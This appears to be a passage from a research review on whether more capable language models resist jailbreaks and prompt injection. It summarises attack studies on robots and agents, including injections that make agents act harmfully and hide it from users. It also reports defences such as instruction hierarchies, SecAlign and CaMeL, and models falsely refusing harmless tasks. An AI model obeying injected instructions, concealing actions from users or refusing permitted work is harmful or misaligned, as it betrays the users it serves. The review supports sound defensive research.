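| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

Among the three OpenAI models, every attack worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and worst on GPT-4o. This is the reverse of what the trend claim predicts, although GPT-4o also had newer safety training. LLaVA, a small open model, was less vulnerable than GPT-4o to the demand for actions but more vulnerable to rewording. A weak planner that is bad at both following a format and foreseeing consequences would show this pattern, but one small model from a different developer isn't enough evidence to be sure.

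A robot's words and actions can also fail to match. Five kinds of jailbreak written for chatbots produced harmful actions only 1% to 14% of the time, compared with 25% for plain requests. The models often complied with the jailbreak in words but stopped responding as a robot's controller. In other cases, a model refused in the field meant for speech but still filled in the harmful movement in the field meant for actions, so a verbal refusal doesn't prove that a robot will stay still. This failure resembles the gap in safety training that makes format attacks work.

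The three attacks also worked on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4 Turbo. They led to the harmful action 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for plain requests.

### Changing a planner's skill

The best way to separate these explanations would be to vary a model's planning skill while keeping its safety training fixed. None of these studies does so cleanly. The larger and smaller Llamas differ in much more than planning, and the safety instruction in *POEX* changes how willing a planner is to make harmful plans but not its underlying skill.

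Zhang, Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They tested a version of LLaVA trained further on experience from a virtual environment, which should improve its knowledge of what physical actions do. After this training, the reworded requests succeeded 49% of the time, down from 60%. The success rate rose from 40% to 46% for role play and from 36% to 38% for the demand for actions, and hardly changed for plain requests.

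This result supports the view that poor understanding of consequences is part of the problem, because the extra training helped against the attack that exploits that weakness. The researchers also conclude that the training made the model more vulnerable to the other two attacks, but this is less certain because both increases are small enough to be due to chance in a test of 277 requests. The drop for reworded requests is probably real, though the study gives the starting figure as 58% in one place and 60% in another.

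Even this test doesn't isolate planning skill. Further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, which might make it more vulnerable without any change in skill. A better test would train one model only on harmless planning tasks, measure how many it completes before and after, and check that it still refuses harmful requests in ordinary chat as often as before. If the model then accepted fewer adversarial plans as its planning improved, lack of competence would be the better explanation for why it had accepted them. If it accepted just as many but completed more tasks, better planning alone would have made the robot more dangerous.

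## Do more capable models also resist better, and why?

In the largest comparisons, attackers usually do somewhat worse against the most capable models. That is serious evidence against the idea that models get easier to attack as they become more capable. But it doesn't show that capability itself protects a model, because the most capable models are mostly recent ones, and developers have probably also trained those more heavily for safety.

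### When the target outscores the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. They first retrained the attacking models so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker then tried to talk each target into fulfilling 50 harmful requests, using four published methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 attempts per request. A separate classifier judged whether any of the answers were harmful.

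The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. When each target faced its best attacker, the attack success rate fell gradually as target scores approached the top attacker's score of about 62%, and quickly above it. After the researchers left out four models that didn't fit the pattern, the targets' exam scores explained 83% of the variation in attack success.

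To predict the result for any pair, they converted the exam scores to log odds and defined the capability gap as the attacker's value minus the target's:

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, so $\delta$ is zero when the two are equal. They fitted a curve to each target's results. The median curve is

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

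where $S$ is the attack success rate. For an attacker that scores 50%, this predicts:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | +1 | 72% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 73% | −1 | 8% |

The predicted success rate depends only on the capability gap between attacker and target, so it declines only if the attacker doesn't keep up with the target. Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective for this reason as models overtake them. But an attacker can also use the newest open model, and a better attack method raises the success rate at any given gap.

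These attacks try to persuade the target in ordinary prose, and the target only has to read it and answer, which even very small models can do. Most of the 29 targets could therefore probably understand and carry out the requests almost as well as possible, so the attack success rate mostly measured whether they complied. This is good evidence that more capable models comply less often when another model tries to persuade them. It is much weaker evidence about encoded requests or long plans, where a more capable target is also better at carrying out the attack.

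The researchers also gave every target the system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) that Meta wrote for Llama 2, so that all of them would start with a similar notion of safety. Models that follow instructions better should also follow this prompt better, which may explain some of the decline. Instruction following helped the defender in the same way in *POEX*, where a short safety instruction made the best planner one of the safer models.

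### Competitions between human attackers and agents

People can invent attacks that a model wouldn't try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition held in spring 2025 by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, and people got each model to break the rules at least once on every task.

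More capable models tended to be a little harder to break, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini scored similarly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but had very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4o, but not more robust to the same degree.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies showed a similar plot from a competition with Gray Swan. He described the relation between GPQA scores and robustness as positive but not dramatic.

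*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a second competition, which tested only injections. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to get the agent both to take a harmful action and to leave any sign of it out of its final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

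The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so attacks on the more capable models succeeded slightly less often. With only 13 models, this isn't statistically significant, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. That rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. Attack success also varied a lot between models of similar capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

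Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, as we would expect if capability helped. The success rates were 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. An attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer didn't give the attack away. When Haiku took the harmful action, its answer met the second condition about 42% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus. Dividing the overall rates by these figures implies that Haiku took the harmful action in roughly 3% of attempts and Opus in roughly 2%. So Opus did better at least as much because its answers revealed the attack as because it ignored the attacker. Opus could surely have written a more misleading answer than Haiku, so its greater skill didn't help the attacker here.

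Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on the other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. These results show little sign that the weaker agents resisted attacks because they couldn't follow them. But all the agents tested run on fairly capable models, and less capable ones might still resist attacks for that reason.

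### Capability or effort?

These comparisons share a confound, because the models on sale differ in safety training as well as capability. An invented example shows how misleading that can be. The figures are attack success rates:

| | Light safety training | Heavy safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 10% |
| Stronger model | 60% | 20% |

At either level of training, the stronger model is easier to attack. But suppose developers sold the weaker model with light training last year and sell the stronger one with heavy training now. Anyone comparing the two would see the attack success rate fall from 40% to 20% and might conclude that capability protects models, but in this example the heavier training caused the drop.

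Davies thinks developers' effort has driven most of the real progress. He measures robustness by how long his team needs to find a jailbreak that reliably produces accurate, harmful information. The team broke every model it tested, but one took about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. He credits targeted investment, such as classifiers that screen conversations for harmful content, and says he hasn't yet seen evidence that greater intelligence is the main cause.

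The time taken is a rough measure, as Davies says. The 10-minute attack was already public, so his team didn't have to invent it. His better evidence comes from a comparison within one model, so capability is held constant. His team took about five hours to get past the model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Some topics may be easier to disguise than others, but the developer's choice of what to protect is a much more likely reason for a thirtyfold difference.

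The four models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their fit also support Davies. Llama 2 in three sizes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 all resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers suspect that Llama 2 refuses too readily in general, and that Meta trained the Llama 3 model on examples of attacks. Later Llama models lost this extra robustness and returned to the ordinary trend. Excluding the four exceptions therefore leaves out some of the best evidence that training matters.

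Models from different developers can also differ widely in how well they resist the same attackers. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models try to persuade nine target models to fulfill 70 harmful requests. The share of requests that led to an answer with the highest harm rating ranged from 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, resisted about as well as OpenAI's newer o4-mini (33% and 34%) and much better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (71%).

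### Larger models without safety training

Researchers can remove the confound by comparing models of different sizes that have had no safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with two model families, Pythia (about 8 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They taught each model simple classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email, and then attacked it by adding a short string of text to each item. An attack counted as successful only if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, because otherwise a small model's ordinary mistakes would look like successful attacks.

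Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. One attack on Pythia models that judged whether film reviews were positive succeeded almost 100% of the time on the smallest model and under 20% on the largest. But in the spam task, the same attack worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

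Howe and colleagues then trained the models on examples of attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, although each example took more computing power. They were also often better at resisting a kind of attack they hadn't seen in training.

The pattern was much more regular in the versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had tuned for chat, where attacks succeeded less often at each step up in model size. The researchers gave each model harmful questions and tried attacks only on the questions it had refused. The smallest model also refused fewer questions without an attack, 56% compared with 98% for the largest. Howe and colleagues attribute the steady trend to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently.

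If that is right, resistance depends on both capability and effort. A more capable model gets more out of the same safety training, but may gain little without it. This also fits the weak correlations in the competitions, where developers differed in how much they had trained their models to resist attacks.

The experiment is a limited test of coupling. The added strings contain no instruction or argument, so the model needs no skill for them to work, and most of the tests had models classify text rather than answer requests. Attackers also kept an advantage at every model size, in that attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually pass to the defender.

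### Instruction tuning at a fixed size

A different design holds model size fixed and varies the training. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compares 23 open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It measures factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because someone presses it to agree with a false one. This tests whether training a model to do what people ask also makes it give in to them, though it isn't a jailbreak, since the answers are harmless.

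Each question had one true and one false answer, and the researchers kept only those on which the model initially favoured the truth. They then added pressure. For example, the user claimed to be very sure of the false answer, an expert endorsed it, or someone offered a bribe for choosing it. Their measure of how strongly a model favours the truth is the truth margin:

$$M = \ln P(\text{true}) - \ln P(\text{false})$$

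The pressure lowers this margin by an amount called the push, and the model changes its answer if the push is greater than the margin $M$. Suppose the push is 3. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% and the false one 10% has a margin of 2.2, so it changes its answer. At 99% and 1%, the margin is 4.6 and the model keeps its answer. A model can therefore become more robust if its initial margin grows or if the same pressure produces a smaller push.

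On the same questions, the base models gave in 23.3% of the time and the tuned models 16.3%. Tuning greatly increased the margin by which models favored the true answer. But relative to how much each model's margin varies from question to question, tuning didn't make the models detectably harder to sway.

The effect of tuning sometimes reversed in small models, which the average doesn't show. De Marez and colleagues compared each pair under whichever kind of pressure worked best on each model, and the tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the rate of giving in by a median of about 42 percentage points where it made them worse, and lowered it by a median of only about 9 points where it helped.

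The two parts of the measure largely explain why. Tuning added only modestly to the truth margin in small models and made them easier to push, but it added much more to the margin in larger models. Larger tuned models gave in less often than smaller tuned ones on both easy and hard questions, while among base models the rate hardly changed with size.

Learning to follow instructions therefore sometimes made small models give in more, as the coupling argument predicts, but usually made large ones more robust. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern, in that larger models benefited more from training in both studies.

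The comparison doesn't completely isolate instruction following. Developers combine instruction training with training on human preferences and safety, and they may tune their larger models more carefully. The paired results also rest on only 87 distinct questions. A model that reliably gives a correct answer doesn't necessarily refuse harmful requests as reliably. An attacker who wants harmful information usually isn't disputing a fact, so a larger truth margin may not help.

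### One message or a whole conversation

Which models are more robust can depend on the attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the replies. These are the attack success rates for eight of them. The single-message rates for the two Nova models are sums of other figures in the report.

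| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks safer than Nova 2 Lite on single messages but far less safe in conversations. The trend between capability and robustness could therefore depend on which of the two tests is used. Conley and Chang also cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. On such a benchmark, a model can appear safer just because it is more capable.

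The effect of size within a family also varies. In conversations, attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 but about 12% on its Mini and Nano versions, which fits the coupling argument. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Opus had the lowest rate and Haiku the highest, but they were only about two percentage points apart. Each rate is based on roughly 470 attacks from about 100 conversations, so the GPT-5.4 difference is probably real and the Claude difference could easily be chance.

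The two columns differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker who can hold a conversation could always open with the single message, so extra turns can't by themselves make an attack less likely to succeed. The lower multi-turn rates for the Nova models must reflect different requests, different attack methods or a different way of counting. Conley and Chang used attacks that Cisco's team had selected to be difficult, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, so these rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

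The two Grok results come closest to varying capability alone. With reasoning switched on, the attack success rate in conversations fell by almost 45 percentage points. Reasoning may have given the model a chance to work out where the conversation was heading, but xAI may also have trained it to think about safety when it reasons.

Reasoning doesn't always help this much. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and letting o3-mini reason for longer made almost no difference. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks they had collected on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it.

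### Figures from developers

Developers publish their own results, but these are hard to use to identify a trend across models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its open model Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure is needed to interpret the first, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests. Beam fails to comply with nearly one in five harmless requests, so some of its caution hinders ordinary users.

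The refusal rate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and another developer's figure might be based on easier or harder requests, so shared tests are more useful for comparing models. Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI also had it tested on Gray Swan's injection arena, the platform used in the 2026 competition. But to separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, developers would also have to disclose how much safety training each model received, which Panfilov and colleagues say they rarely do.

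## Can instruction following improve without raising vulnerability?

Testing defences can show whether following instructions and being easy to attack are really one ability. If even one defence makes attacks fail while the model still does what its users ask, the two can be separated, and the strictest version of the claim that they are linked is false. The argument for a link gets stronger if every gain in safety makes the model less useful by a similar amount. A single defence that makes the model much less useful doesn't prove the link, because the defence may just be badly designed.

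### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared language models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because a sentence on a web page could override the developer's instructions. They wanted models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools.

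"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one. A request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, was split into pieces at different ranks, and the model was trained to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the model was trained to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. The first kind matters because a model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would resist injections but be useless to its users.

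Training with these examples raised robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including jailbreaks, compared with a model trained without them. General capability scores were comparable, but tests such as trivia questions barely measure instruction following. The model trained with the examples still followed most harmless lower-ranked instructions, but it did worse on two sets of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult: questions about the system message and requests that look like jailbreaks.

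Following instructions and ranking them are different skills. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks with two incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put the rule that should take priority in the system message and the other in the user's message. The models followed a rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one, but when given both, they followed the priority rule only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

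Qwen-7B and GPT-4o mini followed single rules about equally well (84% and 85%), but when two rules conflicted, Qwen-7B obeyed the higher-ranked one 9.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 45.8%. The full GPT-4o followed single rules better than GPT-4o mini but obeyed the higher-ranked rule slightly less often, at 40.8%. Geng and colleagues also found that attributing a rule to an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than putting it in the system message. The tests used conflicting formatting rules rather than attacks, and the models are old. But the results show that developers can't expect a model that follows instructions better to also be better at obeying the higher-ranked rule.

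Two later studies extend the training. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B in two steps and tested it on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of injections against tool-using agents. The first step cut the share of attacks in which the agent completed the injected task from 4.2% to 0.9%, and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 25% to 32%. The second step cut attack success to zero, but user task completion fell to 28%. The percentages are consistent with 14, 3 and 0 successful attacks in 330 attempts, so the second step's security gain amounts to three fewer successful attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations of the highest-ranked instructions as the most severe.

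### Treating marked data as data

A simpler approach sorts text into two categories, instructions and data. As *Meta-SecAlign* explains, a method called StruQ has the application put untrusted text in a separate type of message. Well-written software can stop attackers from disguising that text as another type of message, but the model still has to learn to treat it as data.

SecAlign, published in 2025, teaches this with pairs of answers. For example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. Training minimises

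$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{good})}{\pi_0(\text{good})} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{bad})}{\pi_0(\text{bad})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start of training, the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the bracketed term is $\ln 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.

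*Meta-SecAlign* tested SecAlign on a larger model and on agent tasks, and found a large drop in performance where the loss had previously seemed very small. After the training, Llama 3.3 70B completed only 6.2% of its AgentDojo tasks, down from 59.8%. No attack succeeded, but the training had in effect pushed the model below the competence floor, where it could do so little for its user that it probably couldn't do much for an attacker either.

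The cause was that SecAlign's training examples always put the practice injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, that was often the user's request. *Meta-SecAlign* moves about half of the injections to the beginning of the data. It also has the model itself generate the good and bad answers before training, instead of taking them from an outdated model. With both changes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time.

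The defended model even became better at following instructions to rephrase commands without carrying them out. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which often did what the commands asked. Doing so was both a security weakness and a failure to follow the user's instruction.

Attackers who adapt to a published defence have often broken it, even when it had stopped nearly every fixed attack. One attack uses the model's internals to search for effective text, and *Meta-SecAlign* only lowered its success rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 98.1% to 47.1%. Few real attackers have that much access to a commercial model, but *Meta-SecAlign* also cites successful attacks by other methods and says that the problem isn't solved.

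Resistance can also depend on the kind of task. In the same study, injections made Gemini 3 Pro take a harmful action on AgentDojo 2.3% of the time. But when the injected instruction was harmless and appeared in ordinary text, at least one of six versions worked 74.6% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 0.2% and 52.6%. Both are commercial systems that may include hidden filters, so the difference may not come from the models alone. It still suggests that their developers have concentrated on the most damaging attacks.

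### Fixing the plan before reading the data

The third approach leaves the model as it is and changes what it can read when it plans. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design from 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and tests it on teams of agents. Suppose a user wants to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database, but someone has hidden an instruction there to email the data elsewhere.

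1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. Software runs the program and stores the records under a name, without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the values came from. It can block the call if it breaks a rule, such as one against sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

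The hidden instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't send an email, and the program contains no step that sends one to the attacker. The planning model could follow instructions perfectly without making this attack easier, because the attacker's instruction never reaches it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable performance on the user's tasks.

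This protection can fail when agents work in teams. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' example, one agent fetches the records and another sends messages. The agent in charge passes the summary to the messaging agent as part of its instructions, so the messaging agent's planning model treats the injected text as if it came from its user and adds the attacker's email to its plan. The researchers solve this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL without the separate channels, and never when the channels were added.

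CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't read. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separate channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. A more skilled planner can better anticipate what the data will look like, so it loses less task success under this defence, which is the opposite of what the coupling argument would imply.

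CaMeL also doesn't stop an injection from distorting the summary or influencing which of the planned steps the program takes. The shopping agent from the first section could still buy a counterfeit, because hidden text can fool the model that reads the listings. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without rules on the flow of data, so their figures measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

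### Training against jailbreaks

These three approaches mainly address injections. For jailbreaks, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to a plain one. They start with two copies of the model. The "student" receives the jailbreak and writes an answer. The "teacher", which never changes, receives the plain request and scores each token of the student's answer:

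$$\delta_t = \ln P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{jailbreak}) - \ln P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{plain request})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer already written. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given 0.001. Then $\delta$ is 6.2, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. If the student begins with "Sorry", at 0.4 against the teacher's 0.9, $\delta$ is −0.8 and training makes "Sorry" more likely. The student learns from its own answers, whereas an older method trains it to copy a fixed set of the teacher's refusals.

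The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on others. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the answer specific and convincing. Fixed jailbreaks worked 32% to 38% of the time before training and at most 1.1% afterwards. The researchers also trained an attacking model against each target and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests against the original models and on at most 1.2% against the retrained ones.

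This result is impressive but narrow. The training jailbreaks were all role play or invented scenarios, and the attacking model learned from similar examples, so the test doesn't show that the models would resist attacks that use ciphers or demand a particular format.

Instruction following also worsened more than the paper's title suggests. The three models lost between 8 and 16 percentage points on IFEval, which tests whether answers meet checkable requirements such as a word count. Two of them declined much less in other abilities. Qwen3-4B did slightly better on graduate-level science and about the same on mathematics, while gpt-oss-20b lost 5 points on science and 2 on mathematics. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on each.

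Instruction following fell most in two of the three models, as the coupling argument predicts. But the training examples may have caused this, because every one was a harmful request. A model trained without harmless role play could easily become less likely to follow elaborate instructions in general. When Han and colleagues used the same method to stop gpt-oss-20b from agreeing with users' mistakes, its scores on all three tests changed by no more than about 7 points.

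### How much usefulness does safety cost?

The table shows results before and after each defence. For the agent defences, an attack succeeds if the agent completes a harmful action; for consistency training, it succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. The consistency training figures are for the adaptive attacker. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Defence | Model | Attack success | Usefulness | False refusals |
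|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | robustness up by as much as 63% | general scores comparable | worse on two tests |
| System prompt training | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% → 0% | tasks under attack: 25% → 28% | – |
| SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% → 0% | tasks: 59.8% → 6.2% | – |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% → 1.9% | tasks: 59.8% → 84.5% | – |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% → 2.2% | tasks: 89.7% → 87.6% | – |
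| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 4 Scout | 4.9% → 1.2% | tasks: 56.7% → 54.6% | – |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 0.7% | tasks: 43.3% → 42.3% | – |
| CaMeL | average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | tasks: 21.6 points lower, on another benchmark | Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks |
| Consistency training | Qwen3-4B | 95% → 0% | IFEval: 84.3% → 68.4% | – |
| Consistency training | Qwen3-8B | 100% → 1.2% | IFEval: 84.1% → 76.2% | – |
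| Consistency training | gpt-oss-20b | 94% → 0% | IFEval: 74.1% → 62.1% | – |

The results for Qwen3.6-27B contradict the strictest version of the coupling claim. Its attack success rate fell to about a twelfth of what it had been, while its task success fell by 2 percentage points. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models answer ordinary instructions, dropped only from 72.1% to 70.7%. The large gain for Llama 3.3 70B is less typical, because that model had often failed to call a tool or gotten stuck in a loop, and the training happened to fix both problems.

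How much performance a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks seems to depend mostly on the training method. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign left Llama 3.3 70B almost equally hard to attack, but one ruined its performance as an agent and the other improved it. Likewise, consistency training and the older method it replaces both reduced the adaptive attacker's success on gpt-oss-20b to zero, but the model scored 62.1% on IFEval after consistency training and only 10.2% after the older method.

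The four models in the table that received Meta-SecAlign's training show a weaker form of coupling. Before training, attacks succeeded more often against models that were better at AgentDojo's tasks, from 3.4% for the weakest model to 26.7% for the strongest. After training, the order was the same, but the rates ranged only from 0.7% to 2.2%. Some of this order may be unavoidable, because a better agent is also better at completing an injected task, but training reduced the gap from 23 percentage points to 1.5.

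The five models in the CaMeL study show a different pattern when they run without CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of its ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 2.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each completed more than three quarters, and attacks on them succeeded 24.6% and 36.1% of the time. GPT-5.5 completed 87%, and no attacks on it succeeded. This rise and fall in attack success resembles the invented table at the start of this report. But OpenAI may simply have trained GPT-5.5 harder against injections, and the study used fixed attacks, so other attacks might still succeed against it.

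False refusals are the hardest drawback to judge because few of these studies measure them. Claude Fable 5's 52 refusals can't all come from the runs without CaMeL, since it completed 67 of the 97 harmless tasks there. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks and became cautious. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of how it would treat ordinary users.

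Models may lose some usefulness however good the training is. A user might tell an agent to read an email from the boss and do whatever the boss asks. A model that never obeys text marked as data can't do this. CaMeL can't easily do it either, because it has to fix the plan before reading the email. *Meta-SecAlign* offers no protection when the agent must decide which part of its input to follow. For such tasks, the agent needs to judge which requests in the email are reasonable.

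### When the harmful plan comes from the user

None of these designs can help much when the authorised user supplies the harmful plan. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it would turn a harmful plan into a program just as it would a harmless one. *Meta-SecAlign* explicitly treats malicious users as out of scope. An instruction hierarchy helps if the developer's message forbids the request, but many harmful plans break no rule that the developer thought to include.

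A user can enable an attack without being malicious. Someone who finds the soup recipe from the first section online and pastes it into the kitchen robot's instructions gives an adversarial plan the owner's full authority. Software that tracks where text came from will correctly record that the plan came from the user.

Fixed limits on actions can still prevent some of the harm. A forklift can be set not to lift any load above its rated capacity, whoever gives the order. But each step of Huang and colleagues' adversarial plans looked ordinary, so a limit on single actions would miss many of the plans. Checking the whole prompt or schema first, as in the defences against format attacks, can catch more, but only if a model can judge what the plan would do and recognise the harm. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to refuse user instructions that contradict the developer's, and consistency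 training trains it to refuse disguised versions of requests it already refuses. Neither teaches a model to recognise harm that it would otherwise miss.
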